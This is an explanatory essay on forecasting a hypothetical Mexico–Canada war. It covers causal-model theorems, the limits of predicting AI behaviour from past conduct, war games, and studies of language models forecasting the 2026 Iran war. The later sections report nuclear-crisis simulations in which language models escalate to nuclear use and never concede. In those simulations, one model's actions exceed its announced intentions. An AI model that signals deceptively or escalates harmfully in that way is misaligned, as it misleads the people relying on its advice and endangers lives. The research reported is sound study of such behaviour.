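Now suppose the war follows a collapse of the American government. Armed groups hold the roads through Texas and the Midwest, so neither army can get through, and z still has the value "blocked". In past wars, however, the state that blocked passage had a working government, which could also press both sides to stop fighting. Nobody is in a position to do that here, so the figure of 90% no longer applies. If r is the new, unknown chance that a blocked war ends within 90 days, the chance of a short war is

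0.95 × r + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.95r + 0.02

Since r could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer could be anything from 2% to 97%. If the collapse also changes how unblocked wars end, the formula gives a range of 0 to 100%, however many past wars are on record.

The analyst could look for deeper causes. The mechanism that linked blocked passage to short wars has changed, but an army still uses up ammunition and needs ships or roads to replace it. If neither side could supply a force for more than 60 days, that would be a reason to expect a short war whether or not anyone could mediate. The analyst could also study wars fought around a collapsed state, though there are few of them and perhaps none had the enemies on opposite sides of it.

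An analyst who doesn't know whether the mechanism will change can plan for both possibilities. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a method that represents each possible change as an intervention on a causal model. The planner assigns probabilities to the current state of the world and to the changes that may have happened, and updates them together as evidence arrives. If the analyst thinks that a war between Mexico and Canada would have a 30% chance of coming after an American collapse, the chance of a short war lies between 0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 62%, and 0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.97, or 90%. This range is much more useful than 2% to 97%, but the analyst can only calculate it after thinking of the collapse as a possibility.

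### Does coping with change require a causal model?

A causal model helps an AI deal with changed conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, a causal model is also necessary and no other inductive bias can replace it.

They consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a score. The score depends on the decision and on a set of variables linked by cause and effect, each with a limited number of possible values. The set must include every common cause of the variables in it, but the agent doesn't have to observe every variable. The decision affects the score but not the variables, just as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. The best decision must also depend on how likely different states of the world are, since otherwise the agent could ignore the world.

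The agent then has to do well after a very wide range of changes. Someone might fix any variable at a particular value, shift its values, or choose between such changes at random with known probabilities. The agent is told what the change is but can't practise first. If it always makes the best decision, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the complete causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score. This fails only in finely balanced cases that would almost never occur by chance. If the agent's expected score is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss some weak causal links.

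The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent bets on whether a war will end within 90 days and scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. We want to find p, the chance that a war is short when a third state blocks passage. We tell the agent that, with probability q, someone will make a third state block passage, and that otherwise someone will make the war last longer than 90 days. A bet on a short war wins with probability qp, and a bet on a long war wins with probability 1 − qp. An agent that always makes the better bet will therefore switch from "long" to "short" when qp reaches one half. If we raise q gradually and see the agent switch at q = 5/9, p must be 0.9.

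We can similarly find the chance of a short war when there is no blocking. This time, passage stays open with probability q, and otherwise someone ends the war within 90 days. If the agent switches at q = 5/6, the chance of a short war is 0.4. The two chances differ, so blocking must affect how long wars last. The full proof repeats this step for the causes of blocking, the causes of those causes and so on. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables, and the reconstructed models became less accurate as the agents' decisions got worse.

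The paper also proves the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to make good decisions after any of these changes. An agent that could handle all these changes must therefore have learned as much information as the causal model contains, however it was designed or trained.

The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is famous for a similar idea, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem proves something much weaker, which a controller that always does the same thing could satisfy. Their own theorem doesn't cover decisions that change the world, as most decisions in a war do. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this restriction in 2025 by extending the result to sequences of decisions whose effects the agent must take into account.

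### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in a world whose rules stay the same. A world model, in their sense, gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. A robot's world model might include the chance that closing its hand leaves it holding a cup.

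The agent in this theorem can see the whole state of its world, which has a finite number of states. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. For each goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

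If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.075 for 101 steps and 0.024 for 1,001 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore know its world more accurately than one that can carry out only short plans.

This proof, too, depends on where the agent switches between options. Suppose a robot grips a cup successfully with probability 0.3, and it must choose between succeeding at most r times in 100 attempts and succeeding more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. "More than r" is the better choice when r is 10, and "at most r" is better when r is 50. A perfect agent switches when r is about 30, which reveals the probability of 0.3. A less reliable agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate is less accurate for larger δ.

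Richens and colleagues tested this on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not by how much. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their world and agents that choose partly at random. An agent that chooses partly at random still has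 to learn about its environment, though its choices reveal the environment less precisely.

These results are less helpful for unprecedented events than they may appear. The formula allows large relative errors for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is 0.0047, almost five times P itself. The theorem therefore can't rule out an agent that treats a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. It also assumes that the agent can return to any earlier state and that the probabilities never change. These assumptions exclude irreversible actions and changing mechanisms, which are much of what makes a war hard to plan for.

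Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. If two variables always change together, an agent can often plan well without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know when something changes only one of them, as when an epidemic empties an embassy. For an AI that has advised governments on many ordinary disputes, ending the next one sooner would be a new goal, but advising on a war after an American collapse would mean adapting to a new environment.

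### What the theorems leave open about language models

The theorems show what an agent must know if it has a certain ability, but they don't show that any language model has that ability. Nobody has shown that a language model makes near-optimal decisions after every possible change to a set of causes, and the evidence that small changes can disrupt the performance of some models suggests that those models don't.

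The theorems also don't show that training on text will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, however strongly training rewards having one. Text may contain more causal information than a table of past crises, because people write about experiments and explain how things work. A language model could learn from a medical journal that a drug lowers blood pressure without giving the drug to anyone. But there are no experiments on wars between countries that have a much stronger country between them, and historians disagree about what caused even famous wars.

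A system may also contain knowledge that it doesn't use. Richens and colleagues caution that their proof shows that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices, not that the agent uses that model to plan. A causal model of one subject also need not extend to another. A language model might have an excellent model of how ships use fuel but a poor one of how governments respond to a blockade.

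### Predicting what an AI will do after a change

People who rely on an AI's advice face a related problem when they want to know what it will recommend in a new case, though they may have watched it give good advice in thousands of ordinary ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can infer from an AI's past behaviour about what it will do in a new setting, if the AI acts on an internal causal model that the observer can't see. They assume that the AI knows the effects of its decisions in the setting where it was observed and makes the decision it expects to work best.

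Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients, 40% of whom have a particular blood pressure reading. Doctors want to use the AI for new patients who take another drug that gives everyone that reading. The existing records show how the 40% responded to each treatment, but not how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match the records exactly. In one, the first treatment would help 20% of the new patients and the second 80%. In the other, the first would help 80% and the second 40%. Two AIs, each with one of these models, would have behaved identically until now but would choose different treatments for the new patients.

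Observers can sometimes rule out a decision, for example when the new condition was already common in the old setting. It also helps if the AI has worked in several settings, or if observers know that certain causes are absent. But if the AI learns that some mechanism has changed without learning how, no amount of data about its past behaviour can rule out any decision. Suppose an AI has advised Canada on a thousand trade disputes and then learns that "American policy has changed". By this theorem, its past advice alone would not show whether it will now recommend talks or a blockade.

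The theorem concerns what people can infer from an AI's behaviour alone. They can also ask the AI what it would do, test it in simulations or study its internal workings, though each method has weaknesses. They could also tell the AI more about the change. Bellot and colleagues show that even data on how common certain conditions are in the new setting can make an AI's decisions more predictable, provided the AI has the data too.

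### Tests of causal reasoning and world models

Language models are good at stating known causes. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and 97% of the time it correctly identified which one causes the other. But its training text contained plenty about altitude and temperature. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested 17 models on problems where such knowledge didn't help. They described the correlations between variables with names like A, B and C and asked whether a causal claim followed. The models did little better than guessing. Extra training raised their scores, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the problems.

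Both tests are now old. Working out what follows from a set of correlations is a matter of logic, and systems that prove open mathematical conjectures are probably much better at it than GPT-4 was. For a war, the harder part is more likely to be choosing the variables and deciding which arrows belong in the diagram.

Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 study that looked for a world model inside a small neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. The network had never been shown a board, but its internal activity represented which squares held which pieces. When the researchers altered that activity, for example to change a piece's colour, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even if that position could not arise in a real game. The network had learned something about the state of the game that it could use outside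 its training distribution.

A later study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) was less encouraging. They trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its directions were almost always valid, but the map the researchers reconstructed from them included streets that don't exist and implausible flyovers. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, so that the network had to find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random walks through the city handled closures much better than those trained on the shortest routes, probably because their training data included many more routes.

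In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The formula that best matched its answers looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it differed from one group of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned separate rules of thumb that worked for orbits. Newton's law also predicts orbits, but engineers could use it to plan the first spacecraft flight to the Moon as well.

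These were small networks trained on a single subject, so the results may not apply to the best models of late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence about current systems. The model could intervene in the test's small worlds instead of only observing them, so its score suggests that it can learn how a simple world works when it can experiment.

Robots are a harder test because they have to predict the physical results of their actions. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested several trained world models on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. Most models' plans succeeded much less often after even mild changes to the scene. A model's prediction errors were also a poor guide to whether its plan would succeed, so a forecaster of robot behaviour could not simply pick the model with the smallest errors.

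An AI may need to model only part of the world. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) used a language model to select the actions possible in a given situation and predict the results of only those actions. For example, a robot can pick up a block within reach, but not one across the room. In tests with a robot arm at a table, this narrowed the search and earned higher rewards than trying to predict the result of every action. The researchers also proved that an agent able to carry out a range of language instructions must have at least a partial world model.

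This approach has a serious weakness in that it depends on the planner having the right list of possible actions. When Khetarpal and colleagues gave the planner a perfect simulator but the wrong list, it failed badly because it used its limited search on the wrong options. A planner for the Mexico–Canada war could fail in the same way if its list omitted something important, such as Canada asking Washington to stop the supply of American parts to Mexico's air force.

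### Two forecasts from nuclear physics

Theory can sometimes give a correct answer about an event with no precedent. In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and causing more fusion, until the reaction had spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a secret 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

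The fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates over a wide range of temperatures. They didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a far higher rate than they thought likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature, and another process would also have carried energy away. Even so, they wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

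Governments have since carried out roughly 500 nuclear tests above ground, and none ignited the atmosphere. This supports the conclusion but doesn't test the calculation at the extreme temperatures where the margin was smallest.

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September.

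The designers had left out a reaction. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium fuses easily. The rest was mostly lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb had much more tritium than they had allowed for, and more neutrons to keep the reactions going.

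Both forecasts used well-established physics to go beyond the available data, but they handled uncertainty differently. The atmosphere calculation used assumptions that strongly favored the dangerous reaction and showed that it would still die out. The Castle Bravo forecast was a best estimate that treated the uncertain contribution from lithium-7 as negligible. If the designers had assumed that all the lithium behaved like lithium-6, they could have divided the 6-megaton forecast by lithium-6's 0.4 share of the lithium to get 15 megatons. This matches the actual yield only by coincidence, since the two kinds of lithium react differently, but even this crude calculation would have given them reason to clear a much larger area.

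To apply the cautious method to part of the Mexico–Canada war, an analyst could ask whether Mexico could land an army in Canada if it had every merchant ship under its flag, perfect weather and no losses on the way. If the army still ran out of fuel or ammunition within a week, the landing would fail whatever the exact figures were. The conclusion could still be wrong if the analyst repeated the bomb designers' mistake and left out a source of supply, most obviously the United States.

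## Predicting people's choices in a new conflict

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate how nitrogen would behave in a nuclear explosion partly because their calculations didn't affect the nitrogen, but predictions about a government can change what it does. If Canada's planners expect a Mexican landing at Halifax and send troops there, Mexico will probably land somewhere else. Mexico's leaders act on what they expect Canada and the United States to do, while those governments try to guess Mexico's plans. The situation would also be new to all three, so none of them could go by what the others did last time.

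### A game with three players

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, is one way to work through such a problem. Suppose Canada has seized a Mexican ship, as it seized a Spanish trawler in 1995. Mexico can accept talks or send warships. If Mexico sends warships, Canada can release the ship or send its own. If both navies are at sea, the United States moves last and can block the Mexican warships, mediate, or join Canada's side.

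The numbers below are invented. They show how much each government likes each outcome compared with talks, which count as 0.

| Outcome | Mexico | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico accepts talks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico sends warships and Canada releases the ship | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| Both send warships and the United States blocks Mexico | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Both send warships and the United States mediates | 2 | −1 | −1 |
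| Both send warships and the United States joins Canada | −10 | 3 | −6 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting with the last decision. The United States prefers mediating (−1) to blocking (−2) or joining (−6). Canada can foresee this, so it expects −4 from releasing the ship and −1 from sending warships, and it sends them. Mexico can foresee both decisions, so it expects 0 from talks and 2 from sending warships. Mexico therefore sends warships, Canada sends its own, and the United States mediates.

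Now suppose mediation would make the American government look weak at home, so the United States values it at −3 instead of −1. The United States then blocks Mexico. Canada still sends warships, because 2 is better than −4. But Mexico would now get −3 for sending its own, so it accepts talks and the crisis never begins. The outcome therefore depends on whether the United States values mediation at more or less than −2. Canada does better by sending warships whatever the United States does.

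Mexico can't be sure what the United States will do. If it thinks there is a probability p of mediation, and that the United States will otherwise block its warships, its expected payoff from sending them is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

which is above zero when p is more than 60%. With a 5% chance that the United States joins Canada, p has to be more than 67%. To predict Mexico's first move, a forecaster needs to know what Mexico's leaders think the United States will do, and they may be wrong.

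Backward induction works here because each government sees the earlier moves. If Mexico and Canada have to order their ships to sea at the same time, there may be no single solution. Suppose each country gets 3 if only its own ships go, −2 if only the other's go, −6 if both countries' ships go and 0 if neither's do. Each country should then do the opposite of what it expects the other to do. There are two stable outcomes. Only Mexico sends its ships, which Mexico prefers, or only Canada does, which Canada prefers. The payoffs don't determine which will happen. In a third solution, each country sends its ships with a probability of 3/7, so both do 18% of the time. Two rational governments that knew each other's payoffs could therefore still end up in the outcome that both like least.

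The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that two sides trying to coordinate often settle on whatever stands out to both, such as a river as a ceasefire line. What they did in an earlier conflict often stands out, but Mexico and Canada have never fought each other.

### What war games are for

An AI could solve much larger games than these without error, but its solution would cover only the moves included in the game. Mexico might, for example, stop its seasonal workers from travelling to Canadian farms until it got its ship back. If Mexico valued this option at 3, it would choose it in both versions of the three-player game, and the analysis of American mediation would no longer matter. Schelling described the general difficulty in a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020)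 discusses. He wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

A war game reduces this problem by letting other people make the enemy's decisions. In a typical crisis game, a red team and a blue team play the two governments, and a control team tells them what happens. Each team looks for moves the other has overlooked. According to Washingtonian magazine, a good game presents players with an adversary they would probably never have imagined. Its example is a 1998 White House game about bioterrorism, which so impressed President Clinton that he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. Clinton had also been reading a novel about a biological attack. Both the game and the novel could make such an attack easier to imagine, but neither was evidence of how likely it was.

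How a war game ends is a poor forecast because it depends so much on the game's design. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares two games that researchers developed in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation. Players were quick to launch nuclear weapons in the mathematicians' game but held back in the social scientists' game. According to the article, they held back because the social scientists' game was much more realistic and engaged their emotions. A participant in other early games told the broadcaster WGBH that they had expected it to be easy to push the teams to the brink of nuclear war. The first of those games was meant to study the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force, but after many games almost nothing had happened there.

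AI models can play far more games than people can, but the extra games help less if the players share blind spots. Suppose each of ten players has a 10% chance of thinking of some unusual move. If their blind spots are independent, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 65%. Ten copies of one model may all have the same blind spot, in which case the chance stays close to 10%. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares running one model a thousand times to weighing a steak over and over with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong result.

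Models can also repeat history when they should be responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that does this would be a bad choice to play Mexico in a war with Canada, because no such war has happened and the model might repeat the events of a different one.

### Canada's model of an American invasion

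Canada's military recently had to consider a war without a modern precedent. American troops last invaded Canada in the War of 1812, and the two countries have been close allies since the Second World War. In 2026, as American politicians' language about Canada grew more hostile, The Globe and Mail reported that Canadian planners had modelled an American invasion. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said this was reportedly the first such exercise in about a century. In 1921, a Canadian officer named James Sutherland Brown drew up a plan to respond to an American attack by striking across the border and holding out until British help arrived.

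The modern planners estimated that American forces could seize key sites in Canada within a week, perhaps in two days. Since Canada could not win a conventional battle, small groups of irregular fighters and armed civilians would use ambushes and sabotage, as militants did in Afghanistan. Canada might have up to three months' warning, because the planners assumed that the United States would first announce that it was ending cooperation through NORAD, the joint command that monitors both countries' airspace.

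The planners could base the estimate of two days to a week on troop numbers, distances and equipment. The idea of irregular warfare comes from another country's experience, and it applies to Canada only if enough Canadians would fight that way. The three months' warning is the least reliable part of the model because it depends on an American choice. An American government that wanted to surprise Canada would have good reason not to make the announcement, especially after newspapers had reported that Canada was counting on it.

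Michael Day, a retired Canadian lieutenant-general, called the idea of a real invasion "a fantasy" and added that the United States would find it hard to occupy such a large country. Canada can still use the model to watch for a specific warning sign, the end of cooperation through NORAD, though an invasion could come without it.

### Can simulation replace experience?

If an AI could fight millions of simulated wars, it might gain experience of a kind of war that has never happened. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, that this would not take it far beyond human ability. He imagines China's leader, Xi Jinping, asking an AI for the best way to invade Taiwan. A realistic simulation would have to include where Taiwan's troops are, what secret weapons its allies have, how good morale is on each side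 and whether the American public would support intervention. An AI can't deduce these facts from general principles. China also can't hold practice invasions to correct its simulator, the way developers of self-driving cars use records from real roads to correct theirs.

Lee also points out that engineers who simulate a rocket have to simplify it, and they can only decide what to leave out if they know a lot about how real rockets fail. If they have overlooked a possible fault in the rocket, they will probably leave it out of the simulator too. Likewise, if the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had simulated the explosion a million times without the lithium-7 reaction, they would have become more and more confident in the wrong yield.

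People who disagree with Timothy Lee point to chess and Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Isaac King, one of Timothy Lee's readers, argued that the real world also follows fixed rules, the laws of physics, and differs from chess only in having many more possible moves. An AI could then practise in a simulated world as it does on a simulated board. Timothy Lee accepts this for some simple physical tasks. OpenAI, for example, used simulation to train a robot hand that could solve a real Rubik's Cube, although it often failed.

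Self-play works so well in Go for two reasons that don't apply to most wars. First, the computer has the exact rules, so a program that wins on a screen has won at Go, as Lee says. Second, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, a strategy that does well against a perfect opponent does at least as well against anyone else, so the program doesn't need to know who it is playing. This guarantee doesn't hold when there are three players, or when two players could both gain from a compromise. For example, programs that learned to drive only among copies of themselves might all settle on the left side of the road, and would soon crash in Mexico City, where people drive on the right.

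Anton Bakhtin and colleagues found this problem in 2021 in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. They trained a program through self-play alone, using a version of the game without conversation. The program reached a superhuman level in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game its style of play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. In 2022 they combined self-play with records of human games and conversations in a program called Cicero, which ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an online league.

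Still, a simulation can be useful when some facts are unknown, because an analyst can vary them. OpenAI did this with the robot hand, randomly changing features such as friction so that the program learned to cope with a wide range of conditions. An analyst could do the same with the three-player game by varying the American payoff from mediation between −5 and 0. Canada sends warships in every run that reaches its decision, so that prediction doesn't depend on the unknown payoff. The United States would mediate in 40% of cases, but this figure depends on the range the analyst chose, and would be 67% if the range were −3 to 0. More runs would not help to choose between the two ranges, so Lee is right that simulation can't supply the missing fact, but it can show which missing fact matters most. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, makes a similarly modest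 case for simulating nuclear crises. It expects simulations to give leaders a better picture of what could happen, but not to tell them what will.

People predict one another every day without simulating brains, and language models have learned from an enormous record of what people say and do. These facts weaken Lee's claim that computers can't predict people because brains are too complicated to simulate.

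### A war that began after the models' training

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five language models on the first days of the war. The models' training had ended before the war began, so their training data could not have included what happened.

The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March by reviewing the news and interviewing five people in the Middle East about the moments they remembered most vividly. These included the first strikes, the firing of two missiles towards British bases on Cyprus, Qatar's suspension of energy production and the appointment of a new supreme leader in Iran. The researchers wrote 42 questions whose answers they could check later, with three to five about each moment. With each question, they gave a model news articles from 12 outlets that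 were supposed to predate the moment. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, though the oldest were dropped when it became too long. The model then analysed the situation and gave a probability.

An answer's score is 1 minus the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

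| Theme | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks (9 questions) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of war (13 questions) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Spread and escalation (13 questions) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership (7 questions) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
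| All questions | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

This scoring method rewards overconfidence, so GPT-5.4's low scores don't necessarily mean it understood the war less well. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, if they report 70%, but 0.7 if they report 100%. Under the squared-error score used for the war forecasts at the start, they would get the best expected score by reporting 70%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate the scores and warn against using the scores to rank the models.

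Li and colleagues think the models did best on economic questions because the chains of cause and effect are easier to follow. When Qatar stopped producing liquefied natural gas, Asian and European buyers would have to compete for the remaining supply, and prices would rise. The models scored an average of 0.88 on whether prices would increase and 0.91 on whether importers would look for other suppliers. Claude also pointed out that Iran didn't have to sink every tanker to close the Strait of Hormuz, because ships would stop sailing if insurers refused to cover them.

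Even among the economic questions, the models did worst on one about a decision by governments, which was whether naval forces would escort merchant ships. They scored an average of 0.34 on it, and without it the average for the economic questions would be about 0.84. Their lowest score on any question was 0.18, on whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to develop nuclear weapons. They gave withdrawal an average probability of 82%, but it had not happened when the researchers checked. Iran's government was under attack and had reasons both to leave and to stay, and the models gave too much weight to the reasons to leave.

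On the day before the attack, the models' average probability for direct American strikes on Iran was 81%. Their answers differed more on whether the United States might rely on sanctions and diplomacy instead. The answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and treated the American military build-up as a way to gain leverage. Claude's answer was that the build-up was so large that President Trump could hardly withdraw without a major concession. The facts supported both readings, as they often do when one side is trying to look ready for war.

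Several models also rightly discounted a precedent, Iran's limited response when the United States bombed it in June 2025. They argued that Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and were less afraid of a larger war. On average, the models gave Iranian retaliation a probability of 88%, and Iran did retaliate.

Some of this success may come from information the models should not have had. The study quotes Claude's answer to the question about retaliation, which mentions Iranian missile strikes on American bases and the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. The researchers' timeline puts the appointment three days later, so some later news had apparently slipped into the articles. The researchers also asked each model each question only once, and they counted an event as not happening if it had not occurred by the time of writing, at least a week later. With only seven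 questions about political signals and leadership, one or two unusual outcomes could change that average considerably.

The war with Iran was also less novel than a war between Mexico and Canada would be, because the same countries had fought eight months earlier. If the pattern holds, a model would be better at predicting what happens to Canadian car factories when Mexican parts stop arriving than at predicting whether Washington would mediate, though Washington's decision matters more in the three-player game.

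### Nuclear crises between language models

The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne told Axios that militaries already use language models to advise decision-makers (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*). In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put three models in charge of fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in total, with six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns.

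On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne had them move at the same time so that they couldn't solve the crisis by backward induction. Of the 30 available actions, eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting position. Another 11 used diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The last ten ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities.

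In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. In 76%, the crisis escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Payne (2026) adds in *Shall we play a game?* that the models showed little sense of horror, although the game included reminders of what nuclear war would do.

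The games also tested how well a model could predict an opponent from its record. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and never beat another model. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, because it usually didn't carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 did have this habit, but it had shown it on turns when it still had time to recover, and by the 19th turn it was about to lose.

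Claude's record misled opponents in a different way. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which made it seem trustworthy. At the middle levels of escalation, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. Opponents could see this in the record of recent turns but didn't adapt.

### Did the rules produce the escalation?

Payne's rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory quickly. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon, so a player planning such a threat had a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first.

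The instructions also gave the models reasons not to concede. In one scenario, allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, the side that struck first would probably survive, and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Under these conditions, refusing to concede may simply have been good strategy.

The game also included accidents. Once a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and points out that they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the game ended before it could explain the mistake.

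The post also notes that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in no more than 11% of its actions. This is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games because the average game had about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one.

The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, since different models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, the game escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Payne also describes a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which earlier models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.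 Both groups faced the same scenario, so the scenario can't account for the whole difference.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that the cause is the text models learn from, which contains much more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect that the cause is the goals the game sets. They had AI players act for two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute and let the players set their own aims. The players avoided war, even when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

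League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one unchanging model, varying only the goals and the way players choose their moves.

An analyst who asked an AI to play Mexico in the dispute over the seized ship could run a small version of this experiment. The analyst would tell the AI to recover the ship in some games, tell it to avoid a war in others, and give it no goal in the rest. If the AI sent warships only when told to recover the ship, the analyst would still have to find out how much the Mexican government wanted the ship back.

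## What greater intelligence could and could not add

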